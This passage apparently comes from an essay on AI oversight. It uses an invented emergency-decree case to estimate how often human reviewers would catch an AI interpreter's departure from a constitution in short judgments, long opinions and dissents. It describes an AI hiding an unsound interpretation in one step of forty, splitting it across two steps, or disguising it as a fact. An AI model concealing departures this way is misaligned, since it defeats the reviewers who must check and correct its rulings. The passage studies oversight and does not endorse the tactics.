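An invented case shows how these effects could combine. A constitution provides that "an emergency decree lapses after ninety days" and does not mention renewal. The AI interpreter professes to read limits on emergency powers by their purpose, and everyone agrees that this one exists to stop the government from ruling by decree for longer. The government issued a decree on 1 March and renewed it on 20 May, the eightieth day. On 10 July the interpreter rules that it is still in force. Its short judgment is a three-step syllogism:

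- **Rule**: an emergency decree lapses ninety days after its latest renewal
- **Facts**: the government renewed this decree on 20 May, fifty-one days ago
- **Result**: the decree is still in force

The rule departs from the text, because under it a government could renew a decree every eighty days and never reach the limit. A reader who compares the rule with the article will see that the article does not contain the words "its latest renewal". But the judgment gives her no argument to answer, so she can't tell whether the interpreter thinks a renewed decree counts as a new one or that the emergency justifies an exception.

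The same ruling could appear as an opinion with forty steps:

| Steps | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | The parties and the interpreter's power to decide |
| 6–11 | The decree, its dates and its renewal |
| 12–18 | The words and history of the ninety-day limit |
| 19–26 | Renewal in other areas of law, such as licences and leases |
| 27–34 | The emergency and the dangers of a gap in the law |
| 35–38 | Answers to objections |
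| 39–40 | Conclusion and order |

Step 23 is the claim that a renewed decree is legally a new decree, just as a renewed licence is a new licence. It is the only unsound step of the forty. If a reviewer has time to check ten steps and picks them at random, she has a 25% chance of checking step 23. She would have to check thirty-six steps for a 90% chance. If five reviewers each picked ten steps at random and independently, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of them checked it.

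A dissenter could argue that step 23 is wrong because the constitution sets no time limit on a licence, so renewal would not defeat one. Readers would then know which step to check and have an argument to assess.

So far the example assumes that anyone who checks the faulty step recognises the fault. Park and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how often readers would. Their readers noticed 39.4% of omissions, the kind of fault in the short judgment, and 66.3% of invented details, which are closer to the fault in step 23.

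| What the reader has | Chance of catching the departure |
|---|---|
| Short judgment | 39% |
| Long opinion, ten steps checked | 17% |
| Long opinion, all forty steps checked | 66% |
| Long opinion with a dissent that names step 23 | 66% |

On these figures, the long opinion is better than the short judgment if a reader checks at least 24 of its 40 steps. A dissent gives her the benefit of checking every step when she checks only one. But if the dissenting model would make the same mistake in 60% of such cases, it would object in only 40%, and the chance of catching the departure would be about 36%, slightly less than with the short judgment alone.

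The exact percentages are unreliable because Park's readers judged short passages about moral scenes, some would have reported an error in a sound passage too, and none had a constitution to consult. The figure for the dissent is probably too low, since a reader who has seen the objection should recognise the fault more often than one who has to find it unaided.

Real readers do not choose steps at random either. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked people how they look for errors in a model's reasoning. Some began with the overall plan, others with important assumptions or with places where the model repeated itself, and many found long chains overwhelming. A lawyer who starts with the word "renewed" might go straight to step 23. But if the interpreter presented that step as a routine comparison, most reviewers might skip it, and adding reviewers would help much less than the calculation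 suggests.

The error may also be spread over two steps. Step 14 could define issuing a decree to include any act that gives it force, and step 23 could then count time from the date of issue. Each step sounds reasonable alone, and a reader can see the error only by reading them together. A random sample of ten steps has a less than 6% chance of including both.

The interpreter can also hide a departure from the constitution in the short judgment by moving the interpretation into the facts. Suppose the rule repeated the constitution, and the second step gave the age of the decree of 20 May as fifty-one days. A reader comparing the rule with the article would find that they matched. To catch the departure, she would have to know that the government first issued the decree on 1 March, which a judgment this short might not mention.
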